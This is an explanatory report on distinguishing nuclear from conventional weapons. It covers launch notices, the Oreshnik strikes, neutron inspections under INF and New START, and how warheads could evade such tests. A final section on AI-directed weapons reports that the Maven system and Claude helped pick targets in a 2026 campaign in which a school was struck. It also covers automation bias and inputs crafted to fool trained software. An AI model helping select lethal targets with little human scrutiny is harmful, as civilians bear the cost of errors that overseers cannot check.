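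Talks stalled in 2001, when the Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. The two governments also argued about money, taxes and legal liability. Russia refused to carry out the companion agreement on launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration tried again but made little progress, and the effort ended after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

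In 2006 Podvig expected the centre to add to the risks in a crisis, because it relied on live communication and gave neither side a way to corroborate the other's data. His objection is strongest when the country supplying the data is also the one that has fired. If Russia had lost its southern radar and an American missile had left Jordan, American data about the missile's course would come from the attacker. Data about a third country's rocket would be much easier to trust. In 1995 an American officer in Moscow with satellite data on the Norwegian launch would have had no obvious reason to lie.

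### A day's notice or half an hour's

Podvig also pointed out that the 1988 agreement was incompatible with prompt strike. The conventional Trident was a submarine-launched ballistic missile, so the United States would have had to announce each launch a day ahead. The programme, however, aimed to hit a target within an hour. He concluded that Washington would have to abandon or significantly weaken the agreement.

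The four-day window does not solve the problem of mobile targets. A commander could announce a strike on a bunker on Monday and fire at any time from Tuesday until the notice expired. If the target is a mobile launcher that appears for an hour, the commander cannot give a day's notice because he or she does not know the impact area that early.

The missiles that the Pentagon eventually bought probably fall outside the agreement, which avoids the conflict. Arms treaties count a land-based missile as intercontinental if its range exceeds 5,500 km, and Dark Eagle's is about 3,500 km. The Navy's version will fly from submarines, but the United States has argued that a glider is not a ballistic missile. Even the memorandum of December 2000 would not have covered a weapon that never rises above 500 km. The United States could therefore fire these missiles without notice and without breaking any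 agreement, and Russian crews would have no notification to compare with what they see on their screens.

A government could instead give half an hour's notice. Translating the message and passing it to the warning crews might take ten minutes. In the remaining twenty, officers could look up the launch site, check whether the sender's other forces were quiet and perhaps telephone the other capital, but they could not inspect anything. The notice would be most useful after the launch, when satellites and radars could confirm the launch point, the number of missiles and, for a ballistic missile, the destination. No one could check a claim about the warhead until impact.

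### The Oreshnik strikes

Russia gave short notice before it hit Dnipro, in eastern Ukraine, with a ballistic missile on the morning of 21 November 2024, during its war with Ukraine. Ukrainian officials first said it was an intercontinental missile, but Western officials said it was intermediate-range. President Putin identified it as the Oreshnik, a new missile with a non-nuclear payload, and said the attack was a response to Ukrainian strikes on Russia with American and British missiles.

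Russia notified Washington of the Dnipro strike in advance "through nuclear risk reduction channels", an American official said, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the automatic message was sent 30 minutes before the launch. He added that no document obliged Russia to send it because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The 1988 agreement supports him on that point, though 30 minutes' notice would have breached the agreement if it had applied.

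It is hard to say how much the message achieved. According to Semafor's *Russia informed US of ballistic missile attack on Ukraine, US official confirms* (2024), American officials had briefed Ukraine and other allies in the preceding days that Russia might use an experimental missile, so the notice confirmed what they already expected. The missile was also heading for Dnipro, not a NATO country. In a post quoted by Semafor, James Acton, whose work on conventional missiles appears above, doubted that the two governments had ever settled whether notices applied when one of them was at war with a third country.

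Two more Oreshnik strikes followed, on the Lviv region in western Ukraine on 9 January 2026 and on Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026)). The evidence that Russia gave notice of the January strike is thin. A newspaper report reposted as *Russia Pummels Kyiv in Major Missile and Drone Attack* (2026) says that Russia had warned the United States before its past Oreshnik strikes, but does not give details of each.

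The May strike is better documented. *Ukraine, U.S. Embassy Warn of Possible Major Russian Airstrike* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported two warnings the day before. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had received data, some of it from American and European partners, that Russia was preparing an Oreshnik strike, and the US embassy in Kyiv warned of a major attack. IntelliNews' *Russia fires Oreshnik cruise missiles at Kyiv* reported that Russia had notified Washington under the 1988 agreement. That contradicts Peskov's account of the legal position, though Russia could have used the agreement's format and channel without accepting a duty to notify.

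A monitoring channel quoted in NV's *Moscow launched nuclear-capable missile without warhead, adviser says* counted 36 inert dummies falling on Bila Tserkva. Nobody outside Russia could have confirmed that they were dummies before they landed. Another channel thought a second Oreshnik had gone astray that night and hit Russian-held ground near Donetsk, Euromaidan Press reported. If so, even an honest notice of the impact area would have been wrong for that missile. The warning did not soften the political reaction either. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, accused Moscow of "reckless nuclear-brinkmanship", according to DW.

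In June Russia apparently announced a launch that never came. RFE/RL's *СМИ*, a Russian-language report, cited Ukrainian outlets whose source said that Russia had warned Washington of a possible Oreshnik strike between 11 and 14 June, and that the Americans had told Kyiv. That window is four days long, the same period for which a notice under the 1988 agreement stays valid. *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns* (Orlova, 2026) reported that on 12 June Ukraine's Air Force publicly warned of a launch from the Kapustin Yar test range and urged people not to ignore the sirens. On 11 September, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026) still counted only three strikes. Russia may have cancelled the launch or held a drill. It may also have meant the notice to frighten Ukrainians without using up a missile.

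### Channels still open in 2026

The 1988 agreement outlived New START, which expired in February 2026, because it does not depend on that treaty. A 1989 agreement, under which each side announces one major exercise with heavy bombers a year at least 14 days ahead, also outlived New START. Alberque and colleagues infer from the lack of public accusations that both governments still comply. This is weak evidence because the messages are confidential, but the Oreshnik notices suggest that the channel is still in use.

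The two governments also have a hotline between their leaders, which they set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis and have modernised several times. In 2022, early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, their militaries opened a line to avoid clashes. In February 2026 the American command in Europe restored contact with Russian commanders.

A hotline lets a leader explain what a launch notice leaves out, but only if the other side answers. American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998, and their militaries have had one since 2008, but callers on the military line are supposed to request a call 48 hours ahead except in an emergency. Many attempts to call have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants control over any direct contact with the Americans. China broke off defence contacts in August 2022 and resumed them more fully only after a summit in November 2023.

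A government that has made an embarrassing mistake may not call the other side. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan before it crashed. The two countries' notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later.

### Why a reader may doubt the message

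Suppose that during a war the United States tells Moscow that the single missile now heading for Russia is conventional. In the earlier example, Russian officers who had confirmed such a missile put the chance that it was nuclear at 1 in 31. A state planning a nuclear attack could send the same message to delay retaliation. If the officers think a nuclear attacker would be as likely to send it as a conventional one, their estimate stays at 1 in 31.

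Now suppose that officers expect nine in ten conventional attackers to send the message, but only three in ten nuclear ones. In the example, 1,350 of the 1,500 conventional attackers and 15 of the 50 nuclear ones would send it, so the chance that an announced missile is nuclear falls to 1 in 91. The other 150 conventional attackers and 35 nuclear ones would send nothing, so an unannounced missile would have nearly a 1 in 5 chance of being nuclear. If notices became customary, a launch whose notice went astray, as Norway's did, could therefore cause more alarm than it would have without the custom.

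Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. A costly signal is one that a liar would find too expensive to send, either because it requires payment in advance or because exposure brings a penalty later. A liar compares the two sides of a simple inequality:

chance of being believed × gain from being believed > cost of exposure

A government gains almost nothing by lying about a peacetime test, and exposure would damage an agreement that both sides value. Notices of tests are therefore believable, and Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988. A government about to start a nuclear war has much less to fear from exposure, because the attack would give the other side a far greater grievance than the false notice. Decades of accurate notices thus do little to rule out a false one before an attack.

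The gain also depends on the number of missiles. Persuading Russia to wait half an hour would help an attacker little if it had fired one missile, but a great deal if it had fired dozens. Russian leaders would therefore have less reason to believe the message in a large launch, when they would most want reassurance, than in a small one, when they could safely wait anyway.

An announcement is more believable if the recipient can test it with its own sensors. If Washington announces one missile from a named place and a second one appears, Moscow knows at once that something is wrong. Alberque and colleagues criticise the India–Pakistan agreement for allowing several launches in one window, since an attack could be hidden among announced tests. Russian radars could also check a ballistic missile's announced destination, but if Washington promised that a glider would land in Iran, Moscow would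 have to trust that promise for most of the flight. To make a claim about the warhead believable, the sender would have to let the other side examine the missile beforehand.

### What the target learns

A notice that names the impact area is useful to anyone who lives there. The United States passed its information about the Oreshnik to Ukraine, and people in Kyiv had a day to prepare in May 2026. Russia probably did not mind if it fired the missile mainly to intimidate, but such a warning would be a serious problem for a commander trying to hit mobile launchers. If Washington told Moscow half an hour before firing a glider from Jordan at a launcher near Tehran, and Moscow told Iran at once, the crew would have about 40 minutes to move, including about ten minutes of flight at Mach 8. At 40 km per hour, the launcher could be more than 25 km away.

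Washington could give Moscow only the launch area and general direction, as the Hague Code allows. But Russian crews could then check less, since they need the impact area to compare with their radar forecast. Washington could also send the message at the moment of launch. This would give the target only the flight time to react, but Moscow would have no time to consider the message before its satellites detected the plume.

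Whether a warning reaches the target depends on the country that receives it. On 13 October 2026 Zelensky said that Western partners had failed, for the second time in two days, to warn Ukraine before Russian ballistic missiles hit Kyiv (Meduza, *Zelensky says Ukraine’s Western allies again gave no warning*, 2026). Russia might likewise keep an American notice from Iran if it valued the arrangement with Washington more than warning Iran, but American planners could not count on that.

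Advance notice also helps the notified country study the weapon. If Russian officers knew when and where a Dark Eagle would launch, they could point every available sensor at it and record its burn and the start of its glide. The Army would lose some secrecy about the new weapon, but Russian crews would learn to recognise the booster, which would help them identify the next launch.

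## Inspecting missiles to show that they carry no nuclear warhead

Inspectors have to check a claim about a missile's warhead before launch, because nobody can check it during a half-hour flight. They can do so weeks or months earlier, while the missile is still in its silo or canister, because the plutonium in most nuclear warheads emits neutrons that a detector can register from a few metres away. American and Russian inspectors carried such detectors to each other's missile bases for about three decades. Under the treaties, however, they used them to answer slightly different questions, and never had to establish that a ballistic missile's warhead was conventional.

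### Neutrons from a plutonium warhead

About 6% of weapons-grade plutonium is plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own and release neutrons. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a study by American and Soviet physicists, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that each kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second. Four kilograms, a plausible amount for one warhead, would emit 224,000. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, which releases more, so about 400,000 a second leave the surface of the study's model warhead.

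The neutrons spread out in all directions, so the number crossing each square metre falls with the square of the distance:

neutrons per square metre per second = S / (4πr²)

Here S is the number of neutrons leaving the warhead each second and r is the distance in metres. At 10 metres the formula gives about 320, roughly six times the background of 50 that cosmic rays produce at sea level. At 25 metres the signal and the background are equal. A detector can find a weaker signal by counting for longer, but doubling the distance requires sixteen times the counting time. A hand-held detector could find this warhead in one minute at 15 metres and in an hour at about 40.

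If the warhead were in flight 1,000 km away, only about one of its neutrons a year would cross each square metre, even with no air to absorb them, which is far too few to detect.

### Counting warheads through a canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep its longer-range SS-25s. Both travelled in sealed canisters on trucks, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two sides agreed to compare the neutrons coming through the canister walls.

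The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used radiation readings to tell SS-25 missiles from SS-20s. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited a base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and recorded a benchmark reading for each type, while Soviet escorts checked the figures. Inspectors at a converted base then measured every canister from the outside. If a reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark, they accepted the missile as an SS-25. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings.

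Three warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a 50% margin left room for error without letting a fully armed SS-20 through. An SS-20 with two warheads removed might have passed, and the random opening guarded against that. The inspectors did not need to know how a Soviet warhead worked, because they compared one reading with another.

According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, this was the only provision in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. Sandia designed the detectors, and the two governments later approved them for inspections under START and New START, as Sandia Lab News reported.

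### A New START inspection, step by step

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed strategic forces. The *New START Annex on Inspection Activities* and the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* set out how inspectors checked the number on a missile:

1. The host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried.
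2. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to visit. Within an hour, the host had to freeze activity there. No missile could leave, no closed silo door could open, and no crew could start work on warheads.
3. At the base, the inspectors chose a missile. If it stood in a silo, a satellite receiver had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres from north to south.
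4. The inspectors watched, normally from within 50 metres, while the host opened the silo or launch tube. The host could take the missile's front section to a separate room, which the inspectors searched first. They then watched or sealed the exits while the host's crew prepared the section out of their sight.
5. The crew put a cover over each warhead to hide its exact shape. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, to count the covered cones.
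6. If the host said that some object on the front section was not a warhead, such as a decoy or a piece of ballast, it had to prove this to the inspectors. It could choose to do so with a neutron detector.
7. Both sides signed a report of the results.

The annex specifies the neutron test closely. The escort first takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section and averages them. The average, B, gives a comparison number:

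comparison number = B + 4√B, rounded up

The escort holds the detector between 7 cm and 2 metres from the object, at a point that the inspectors choose, and takes two more readings. If their average does not exceed the comparison number, "the inspected object is, in fact, a non-nuclear object". If it does, the report records this, and the annex specifies no further step. Random variation between the two averages is about √B, so a non-nuclear object should fail only about three times in 100,000.

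Both sides also had to trust the detector, so each could partly dismantle the other's equipment before accepting it. The approved sets then stayed at the airport in sealed containers. The inspectors chose which set to use and tested it, in some cases with a small neutron source.

These rules would not have shown that a Trident carried only conventional warheads. New START counted conventional and nuclear re-entry vehicles alike as warheads, so a host had nothing to gain by proving that one was conventional. The neutron test applied to other objects on a missile that carried at least one nuclear warhead. The closest precedent was for bombers, where a host could use the detector to show that an object under the wing, such as a cruise missile, was not nuclear. Adapting the test to a conventional ballistic missile would require a new agreement but could rely on the same physics.

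### Warheads that could pass the test

Highly enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium, about 1.6 a second per kilogram. Fetter and colleagues modelled a warhead with 12 kg of this uranium inside a tamper, a heavy layer that briefly holds the exploding core together. In their model, 1,400 neutrons a second leave the warhead if the tamper is depleted uranium, and 30 if it is tungsten.

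The table shows how these warheads would perform in the New START test, assuming the minimum sensitivity that the annex sets for Russian detectors and the longest permitted counting time, 150 seconds. Under these assumptions, the background is about 15 counts and the comparison number is 31.

| Warhead model | Neutrons per second | Count at 7 cm | Count at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg plutonium | 400,000 | about 106,000 | about 1,900 |
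| 12 kg uranium, depleted-uranium tamper | 1,400 | about 390 | 22 |
| 12 kg uranium, tungsten tamper | 30 | 23 | 15 |

The plutonium warhead fails by a huge margin at either distance. The first uranium warhead fails only if the detector is close, and the second would pass as non-nuclear even with the detector almost touching it. Fetter and colleagues designed the second as a worst case and doubted that either country had anything like it. Designers generally prefer plutonium when a warhead must be small and light, as on a missile, but a government that expected neutron inspections would have a reason to build the uranium version.

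A host could also hide a plutonium warhead behind shielding. Fetter and colleagues calculated that concealing one from a hand-held detector counting for one minute at a distance of one metre would require a blanket of lithium hydride 20 cm thick and weighing at least 300 kg. Few missiles could fly with that much extra weight, but a host could fit the blanket for an inspection and remove it afterwards. Using purer plutonium would also reduce neutron emissions, at a cost estimated in 1990 at one to several million dollars per warhead.

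Inspectors can counter both tricks by sending radiation into the object. High-energy X-rays reveal any dense mass, whether it is a uranium core or the shielding around one, and a beam of neutrons can make uranium split and emit radiation that inspectors can detect. But a sharp X-ray image would also reveal how the weapon is built. Fetter and colleagues suggested that the two sides jointly write a computer program to examine the image and show inspectors only whether it contained a suspicious lump of dense material.

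Britain and Norway built a device, called an information barrier, that measures a sealed container's radiation and shows inspectors only a red or green light. The host worries that a device built by the inspector might leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host might rig the light if it builds the device. They can build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

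This problem is much smaller when the warhead is conventional. An honest host has no nuclear design to protect, and a neutron count equal to the background reveals nothing about the conventional weapon.

### The Menzingen exercise

On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research tested an inspection for the absence of nuclear weapons at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. In the scenario described in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), two countries had agreed by treaty to remove all nuclear weapons from storage at bases with aircraft or missiles that could deliver them, and inspectors had come to check one base.

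Inspections to show that a missile carries no nuclear warhead suit shorter-range weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Podvig put the American stock of nuclear warheads for such weapons at about 230, of which about 100 were in Europe, and the Russian stock at about 1,800. Neither country normally keeps these warheads on its missiles or aircraft. Both keep them in guarded stores, some on the same bases, and crews could load them quickly. If the warheads were at distant depots, loading them would take longer, and the other side's satellites would have a better chance of spotting the trucks.

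The inspection team followed procedures adapted from New START and the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. The team used satellite images of the site, and the hosts had to show that selected items in storage were not nuclear. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues measured radiation with both neutron and gamma-ray systems and later reproduced the results in a laboratory.

Podvig concluded that the approach was workable. The exercise is good evidence that two teams can complete such an inspection in a day without exposing military secrets. It is weaker evidence that they would detect cheating, because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and the hosts wanted the experiment to succeed. Such inspections also cover only listed sites, so they would miss a warhead hidden in an undeclared building.

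### From the inspected missile to the one in flight

If Russia and the United States adapted these methods to Dark Eagle, inspectors could take two 150-second readings beside each of a battery's eight canisters in about 40 minutes, without opening any, and then put a numbered seal on each one. A broken seal at the next visit would show that someone had opened the canister. Fetter and colleagues similarly proposed in 1990 that cruise missiles be measured when the crew fits the warhead, and that each canister then be sealed and tagged with the warhead type.

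Measuring every canister would be important, because random checks can miss a small number of violations. Under New START, each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles and bombers, and normally checked the warheads on one missile per visit. Ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one violation if the host had cheated on a tenth of its missiles, but only about a 10% chance if it had cheated on one in a hundred. That was tolerable for a treaty limiting totals, because a few extra warheads change little among 1,550. But an officer watching a single missile fly toward Moscow needs to know whether that missile carries a nuclear warhead.

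The officer must also link the plume on the screen to a canister that inspectors have measured. This is possible with Dark Eagle because no nuclear missile uses its booster. If inspectors had checked every Dark Eagle missile, the officer would only need to recognise the booster's burn. If the inspections persuaded the officer that a nuclear attacker was only a hundredth as likely as a conventional one to use this missile, the chance of a nuclear warhead in the wartime example would fall from 1 in 31 to 1 in 3,001.

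Inspections would have been much less useful for the conventional Trident. Russian inspectors could have measured the two conventional missiles on each submarine in port, and the crew could hardly have changed the warheads at sea. But each submarine would also have carried nuclear Tridents, and a satellite that detected a launch could not have identified the tube the missile came from. Russia therefore could not have used the inspection results to tell whether that missile was conventional.

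Even a good inspection becomes less reassuring over time. A seal records tampering, but inspectors don't learn of it until the next visit, and they would probably lose access in a crisis, when the reassurance would be most useful. If the officer thought a secret swap was fairly easy and put the likelihood at a tenth instead of a hundredth, the chance would be 1 in 301, no better than in the earlier example where the glide path was the only clue.

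Other countries would gain very little from these inspections. New START was a treaty between two governments, and even the site diagrams that guided inspectors were confidential. Chinese officers who doubted that the canisters on Guam held only non-nuclear missiles would have had to rely on Russian inspectors' findings, if Moscow had shared them.

### Mistakes before any launch

Inspections address pre-launch ambiguity, which Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, considers potentially more dangerous than confusion about a missile in flight. Pre-launch ambiguity can last for weeks, which gives a worried government time to raise alerts, move forces or attack. It can also affect countries that cannot launch nuclear weapons on warning. Mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one can add to the risk of escalation before a launch, but not once the missile is in the air, because the mistake then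 gives nobody a reason to fire.

In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence found the missiles but judged them conventional, and the military planned an invasion on that basis. American leaders also assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba had nuclear weapons. In 1973, a false belief that Soviet warheads were on their way to Egypt helped cause an American nuclear alert. In 2017 North Korea denounced flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear drills, although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994.

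None of these mistakes led to nuclear use, and Acton accepts that its probability is extremely hard to estimate. The invasion plans are the most troubling case. A leader who fears that an incoming missile is nuclear can usually wait for it to land, as the earlier examples showed, but commanders who wrongly believe that an enemy's missiles are conventional may bomb them or land troops in front of them.

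Acton does not expect governments to give up weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. He recommends that the United States propose a joint ban with Russia and China on ambiguous weapons of intercontinental range. He also wants each country to declare, publicly or privately, which of its missile and aircraft types are nuclear, conventional or both, and to discuss any visible differences between versions. Meanwhile, American planners should assume that each side may misjudge the other's weapons, and should weigh that risk before buying an ambiguous system or striking one.

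Most of these steps need no inspectors, so governments could adopt them quickly. But a declaration about a missile type is as easy to falsify as a launch notice. A neutron test could support a declaration that a type is purely conventional, but for a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, it shows only what was inside on the day of the test. A Menzingen-style check that the base holds no nuclear warheads would give longer-lasting reassurance.

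### When the owner is wrong

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, six under each wing. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing still had nuclear ones. The crew that collected them from storage had skipped the required checks, which included looking through a small window in the missile. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. The next morning, a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under the other wing. The bomber then flew to Barksdale, where it sat for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force knew where the six warheads were.

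If the United States had told Russia that day that the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, the statement would have been sincere but false. Neither game theory about liars nor a record of accurate notices covers this case. A neutron reading would have revealed the error, since even at two metres the plutonium model above gives about sixty times the comparison number. Inspectors measuring the missiles for a foreign government would also have protected the Americans from their own mistake.

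The conventional Trident would have created more opportunities for such a mistake, because crews would have handled both kinds of missile at the same depots and loaded them into the same submarines. Sending the wrong cruise missile to Louisiana did no physical harm, but firing the wrong Trident could have started a nuclear war. To prevent that mistake, the Navy would have needed at least a physical check of each warhead at loading, a fixed tube for each conventional missile, and launch orders that could not open any other tube.

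### The end of New START

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020, after 328 visits, and they never resumed. Russia blocked a restart in August 2022. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation that February, according to the 2024 update of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty could not be extended again and expired on 5 February 2026.

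The United States and Russia thereby lost the legal basis for their inspections, as well as the treaty's regular exchanges of data on missiles, launchers and their locations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation believes satellites cannot replace this data.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. When the treaty expired, President Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. American officials wanted any successor to include China, which has long refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellite images show silos and submarines well enough to give some check on that promise, but they cannot show how many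 warheads a missile carries.

A successor to New START that covered conventional missiles or shorter-range weapons would need inspections in more sensitive places than New START did. In 2020, when the United States and Russia discussed a freeze on all their nuclear warheads, Russia called the American verification proposals "unacceptable".

Tamara Patton and Podvig proposed in 2025 that countries could prove claims about their weapons without a treaty. In what they call demonstrative verification, a state makes its case publicly. It publishes a detailed protocol, relies on open data instead of intelligence estimates, and may bring in independent observers, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* explains. The United States could let Swiss or Norwegian physicists measure every Dark Eagle canister and publish the measurements. China could then examine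 the same evidence as Russia. The observers would still have to know that they had seen every missile. For Dark Eagle, outsiders could compare the number of canisters with the purchases in American budget documents. Russia and China publish no comparable figures for their missiles.

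## What a rival cannot see in an AI-directed weapon

A neutron detector beside a Dark Eagle canister could show whether the missile inside was nuclear. Because the missile flies where its crew aimed it, a rival would learn most of what it needs to know about the weapon from that reading. But if inspectors measured every AI-directed drone at an airbase and found no plutonium, the neighbouring country would still not know whether a person has to approve each attack, or what the drones' software would do in untested conditions.

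The first hidden fact, the payload, poses the same problem as it does with missiles. The other two are new, because a weapon's appearance gives no clue to them. Analysts have relied mainly on surveys and wargames to study how rivals might cope with these unknowns, and the 2026 war with Iran added a real case.

### One airframe, several payloads

The American B-21 bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons and will reportedly be able to fly with or without a crew. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear weapons, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green thought the Air Force very unlikely to fly it uncrewed with nuclear bombs aboard. General Robin Rand, then commander of the American bombers, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. A foreign officer who detected a B-21 could not see whether it had a crew or what weapons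 it carried.

Other governments may choose differently. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Uncrewed bombers are attractive because they could stay in the air longer. B-2 crews have flown for 40 hours at most, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80, and refuelling could extend that to several days. A government that fears losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some of them in the air all the time. A rival would then be in doubt for days instead of half an hour. A ballistic missile in flight is on its way to a target, but a drone on patrol may not be attacking anyone, so a rival can learn little from its take-off.

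Uncrewed submarines are harder to check. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran a wargame called Aquatic Tiger on long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. Its account lists concealment among the drones' advantages over aircraft and limited communications among their drawbacks. The same drone could carry sonar on one voyage and mines on the next. Inspectors could check for a nuclear warhead only in port, because a few metres of seawater absorb nearly all the neutrons a warhead emits.

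Russia's Poseidon torpedo is an exception, since the doubt is about who controls it after launch rather than what kind of warhead it is meant to carry. President Putin confirmed in March 2018 that Russia was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a very large nuclear charge, for use against coastal targets and aircraft carriers.

### Who can still call off the attack

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), from the American research institute RAND, explained that Poseidon would therefore need some ability to act by itself while evading American anti-submarine defences. A Russian report suggested that it might use AI for this. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton instead expected it to take a simple, fairly direct route because that would be more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon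 could choose its own target.

The Poseidon torpedo would look the same on sonar whether or not it could receive orders after launch. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, about 130 km per hour, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the war could end in that time. A ceasefire would not stop a torpedo that could not receive orders. If it could receive them, Moscow could call it back, though a fault in the link or a hacker could also interfere with it.

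Whether a human controls a drone that depends on radio can change in mid-flight. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs weapons able to finish their missions without human control where communications are impossible, because China would jam the links. But a defender who jams such a drone may cut off the only person who could have stopped the attack, and would have no way of knowing it.

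Automated launch arrangements raise the same question about a whole nuclear arsenal. The best known is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to accounts that draw largely on former Soviet officers, it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors watched for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
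3. If they registered one, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

This fits Khromov's notes on a reserve command post that could order retaliation after it lost contact with the leadership. But accounts differ on how automatic the system was, and some former officials said it never entered service. In most accounts a person made the final decision, but that person was a junior officer in a bunker, not the head of state. American officers could not have told from outside whether the system existed, let alone whether it was on that day.

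Even a rival who knew for certain that a person had to approve an attack would not know how much thought went into the approval. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final decision on whether to fire, but they believed their automated radar when it was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

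Official promises of human control, such as the one the American and Chinese presidents made for nuclear launches in 2024, mostly concern the final approval. Software may already have shaped the choice by the time a person approves it. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) reported that experts worry most that nuclear and conventional targeting decisions are becoming harder to keep apart.

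### Behaviour in conditions nobody has tested

In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, parts of their fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Their software followed rules that people had written, but it failed in a situation its testers had missed. Errors of this kind are nearly unavoidable in large programs. NASA eliminated them from the space shuttle's software with great effort, but that program had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

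Software trained on data is harder to examine because its behaviour does not come from written rules that an engineer can read. An opponent can also design images or signals that make the program misidentify what its sensors detect, often with high confidence. A defender who tries this against an incoming drone might save the intended target but send the drone toward something else.

The owner of a weapon can normally find out whether it is nuclear and whether a person must approve its use, but may not know what its software will do in a new situation. At Minot, a look through the missile's window would have corrected the Air Force's mistake about the six warheads, but no comparable check exists for how software will behave in conditions nobody foresaw. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of the whole danger and argues that politicians will always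 make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Simulations reveal little about how software would behave in a real crisis. In September 2026, War on the Rocks described an experiment in which AI players in a simulated nuclear crisis escalated less than in earlier work. The experimenters had left out fixed goals and let the models write their own moves, but they did not know which change reduced the escalation. If researchers who run the software cannot explain such a difference, a foreign intelligence service has little chance of predicting one.

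### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while other counts exceed 170. Most of the dead were pupils.

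The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that the Air Force Times reported. An American intelligence analyst noticed and flagged the changes in 2019. The people who chose the targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

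American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in the campaign and helped choose the weapons. Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

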